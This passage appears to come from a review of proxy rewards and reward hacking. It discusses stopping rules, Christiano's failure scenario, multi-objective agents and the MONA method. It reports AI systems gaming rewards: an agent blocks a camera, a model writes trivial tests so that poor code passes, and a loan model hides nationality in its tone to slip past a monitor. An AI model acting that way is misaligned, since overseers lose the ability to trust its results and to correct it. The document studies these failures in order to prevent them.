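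The angle between the proxy reward and the goal reward is about 72 degrees. When the angle is below 90 degrees, optimising the proxy also improves the goal reward at first, as long as the policy can move freely. Once the policy reaches the limit of what is possible, optimising the proxy further can lower the goal reward. This is less likely when the angle is smaller.

Karwowski and colleagues turn this into a stopping rule. The designer chooses θ, the largest plausible angle between the proxy and the true reward, and stops before the first update for which

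gain in proxy return / change in visit counts < sin(θ) × size of the proxy reward.

The size is the length of the reward vector after removing any part that can't affect which policy is better. In the example, the proxy reward rises by 1.41 per unit of change while the agent adds both kinds of video, and by 1 once it adds only clickbait. With θ at 72 degrees, the threshold is 1.34, so the rule stops training at two videos of each kind, where the true reward is highest.

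The rule prevented every drop in the experiments, but it gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. This is because it has to protect against every true reward within the angle θ, including unlikely ones. For example, if clickbait had been worth +0.5, stopping at the same point would have given a true reward of 3 instead of the available 4.5. If θ is too small, however, the guarantee no longer holds.

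Estimating the angle may require some judgements of the true reward, which are hard to obtain, and visit counts are difficult to calculate for a large system. The rule also doesn't help an agent that never found the true goal, because it only determines when to stop pursuing the proxy.

### Christiano's argument

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, extended this concern from single agents to society in his 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*. He argues that trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. For example, a campaign can test many messages to find out which ones win votes, but it can't use the same method to help voters work out which candidate would bring about the society they want, because nobody can check the answer soon enough.

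Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between how well we can pursue easily measured goals and hard-to-measure ones. He predicts that people will use proxies, such as profit in place of value to customers or reported crime in place of safety, and that these will diverge from what people want as optimisation gets stronger. For a while, people will notice the problems and improve the proxies. Eventually the systems will become too complex for people to keep doing this, and the many systems pursuing simple goals will resist reform.

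The experiments support parts of this argument. When van der Knaap and colleagues delayed the half-cheetah's forward reward, the agent failed to learn to run. In Cai and colleagues' live test, a weighted sum of watch time and interactions raised watch time but lowered shares and comments. But designers could still compute the neglected rewards in these cases, and so could protect or reconstruct those rewards, whereas Christiano is mainly concerned with goals that people can't score even at the end.

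Models also don't always learn an easily measured goal before a more important one. Zheng and colleagues' models learned to choose the right tool before they learned the required format, although the format was simpler to check.

Evidence that strong optimisation separates proxies from goals is mixed. Ichihara and colleagues' translation model scored high on readability after it stopped writing in Japanese, but Karwowski and colleagues found no drop in true reward in about four-fifths of their experiments. A penalty for answering in the wrong language removed most of the translation problem, which fits Christiano's prediction that people can fix proxies for a while.

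None of these experiments tests his claims that problems will outgrow people's ability to notice them or that institutions will resist reform. Those claims depend on politics and economics as well as on training algorithms.

The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2019 that Christiano was predicting an extreme version of the conflict between employers and workers. He argued that economic research on such conflicts gives little reason to expect them to become catastrophic as agents get smarter. Holmstrom and Milgrom's results partly support his case, because employers who know that a measure is incomplete can weaken incentives, monitor more closely or redesign jobs. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, by contrast, assumes that nobody corrects the reward.

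However, these remedies work only if the employer knows what the measure leaves out. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson pointed out in a 2020 review that economic models rarely consider agents much more capable than the people they work for, so the existing research does little to settle the question.

### Language models with bounded objectives

One response to a narrow proxy is to add more objectives. In *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert argue that each objective can guard against harm from pursuing the others. For instance, a system that also values people's autonomy has a reason not to make them happy by confining them. They favour combining objectives in a way that penalises losses more than it rewards gains, so that a large gain on one objective can't easily compensate for a loss on another.

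They acknowledge that designers don't know how to put such objectives on comparable scales, and that more objectives may make an agent harder to predict. An agent with many objectives and a strong aversion to losses might never act. They suggest that such an agent could ask a person to choose.

Adding objectives also works only if the agent keeps balancing them. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested this with two language models in four simple simulations, with ten runs of 100 steps each. In one simulation, the model had to harvest a renewable resource without exhausting it. Two others required homeostasis, which means keeping a quantity near a target because too much and too little are both bad; one had a single target and the other had several. In the fourth, the model had to balance two objectives that had no upper limit but gave diminishing returns.

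When objectives have diminishing returns, a model earns a higher combined reward by balancing them than by neglecting one. For example, if utility is √a + √b and the model has 100 units to divide between a and b, an even split gives 14.1, while putting everything into one objective gives 10.

The models often behaved well for many steps and clearly understood the instructions. They then drifted into a few recurring patterns, such as ignoring the targets, increasing one quantity without limit or copying their own earlier actions in a cycle. Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that the models weren't just confused, because confusion wouldn't so consistently look like maximising a single objective.

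This is evidence that a model can lose a balance it had been keeping. The models weren't trained on these rewards, so the result doesn't show whether crowding out happens during training. Copying could also explain some of the drift. If a model takes the same action several times in a row, it may repeat that action because its history makes it the expected next one, and repeating "increase a" looks like maximising a. Restarting the model halfway with only the current quantities and instructions would help to show how much of the drift comes from copying.

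### When the distant reward is the problem

Most of the methods above try to give a distant reward more influence. That makes sense if the reward is correct, but an agent may exploit a flawed one. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) therefore prevents distant rewards from influencing earlier actions.

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. An ordinary agent chooses each action for its immediate reward plus all the rewards it can expect later. A MONA agent maximises only

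immediate reward + approval,

where the approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be for the future. This is the same as a discount factor of 0 with an extra reward at each step. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only if each step looks good to the overseer. It has no incentive from training to set up a later reward by means the overseer wouldn't approve.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in a small gridworld, where an agent earned 1 for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 at every step. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. The designer wanted one box in the hole, and an agent that did this earned slightly less than 1. An agent that first blocked the camera with a box could put both boxes in the hole and earn almost 2. Without discounting, blocking the camera earned more if it took fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents with a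 long enough planning horizon blocked the camera, but the MONA agent didn't.

In another experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An evaluator rewarded it for valid, correct tests but didn't check whether they covered the whole problem. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning wrote very simple tests and then poor code that passed them. It earned more reward than the MONA model, but the MONA model's code did better on separate, high-quality tests. Both models were rewarded in the same way at each step, and their training differed only in whether the reward for passing the tests could influence how the model wrote them.

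In a third test, the model summarised a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. The ordinary model learned to describe the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never penalised it. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed.

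These results depend on how the overseer gives approval. In one version, Farquhar and colleagues calculated approval by letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision and measuring the outcome. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, because the fixed copy responded to that signal. Approval therefore has to reflect whether a step seems sensible rather than how well it turned out.

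An agent trained with MONA probably won't learn brilliant steps that look like mistakes, such as AlphaGo's move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol, because the overseer won't approve them. MONA also doesn't stop cheating that takes only one step, so a model in the programming test could still hard-code the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, preferring better monitoring. They also cite Richard Ngo's objection that a model trained this way may still learn to pursue its own long-term aims.

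The experiments were small, with two steps per episode in the language-model tests, and Farquhar and colleagues designed them so that cheating would earn more reward. The experiments show that approval can work better than a flawed distant reward, but not how often real tasks have this problem. Karwowski and colleagues found that optimising a proxy did less harm in short-sighted agents, which is consistent with MONA's results.

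A dense approval signal is also a proxy, and an agent trained only on it will neglect long-term outcomes. Whether that is good depends on whether the designer trusts the overseer's judgement of each step more than the measured outcome. An outcome such as a robot's distance is easy to trust, but a research agent measured by whether its report persuades readers may have learned to manipulate that outcome.

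### Checks for designers

Before changing the weights or the algorithm, a designer can run three inexpensive checks.

It helps to log every reward channel separately, because a graph of the total can hide a decline in one of them. When Ichihara and colleagues trained a Llama model with GRPO, its combined score rose while its translation accuracy fell. A commenter on Smith and colleagues' post similarly argues that a person can inspect a list of separate values but not a single number built from them.

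Logging the rewards isn't enough when the goal has no reward of its own. In Farquhar and colleagues' programming test, the measured rewards rose while the code got worse, and only the separate tests showed the decline. A designer can plot a small, resource-intensive measure of the goal next to the rewards, but should keep it out of training, since an agent trained on it could learn to exploit it too. If the rewards keep rising while this measure falls, further training is making the agent worse at the goal.

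A designer can check whether a proxy reward is crowding out the goal by training an agent on the rare reward alone, using several seeds. In MysteryPath, agents trained this way sometimes reached the goal, but they never did when they were also penalized for each step off the path. A designer who sees the same pattern should remove or delay the penalty, or add an exploration bonus. If the agent also fails with the rare reward alone, the designer should first make that reward easier to find or to trace back to the right actions.

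The designer also has to watch what the agent does, because a high reward may not mean success. In the camera gridworld, an agent rewarded only for boxes in the hole would still have a reason to block the camera. If the agent earns the rare reward by cheating, giving that reward more weight will make the problem worse.

Designers can check a proxy reward by using it to score both a policy known to reach the goal and the shortcuts an agent might take. In the three-state example from Marklund and colleagues, this comparison exposes the mistaken reward, because staying at the means earns nearly five times as much reward per step as seeking the goal. Making the goal 100 times as valuable doesn't change that ratio if the reward for the means stays at a twentieth of the goal's.

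A proxy reward is also risky when a shortcut scores as well as the intended behavior. In the programming test, the model could earn close to full marks by writing honest test cases and a correct solution, or by writing trivial test cases and code that passed only those. The reward didn't favor the honest approach, and the trivial one was easier to learn.
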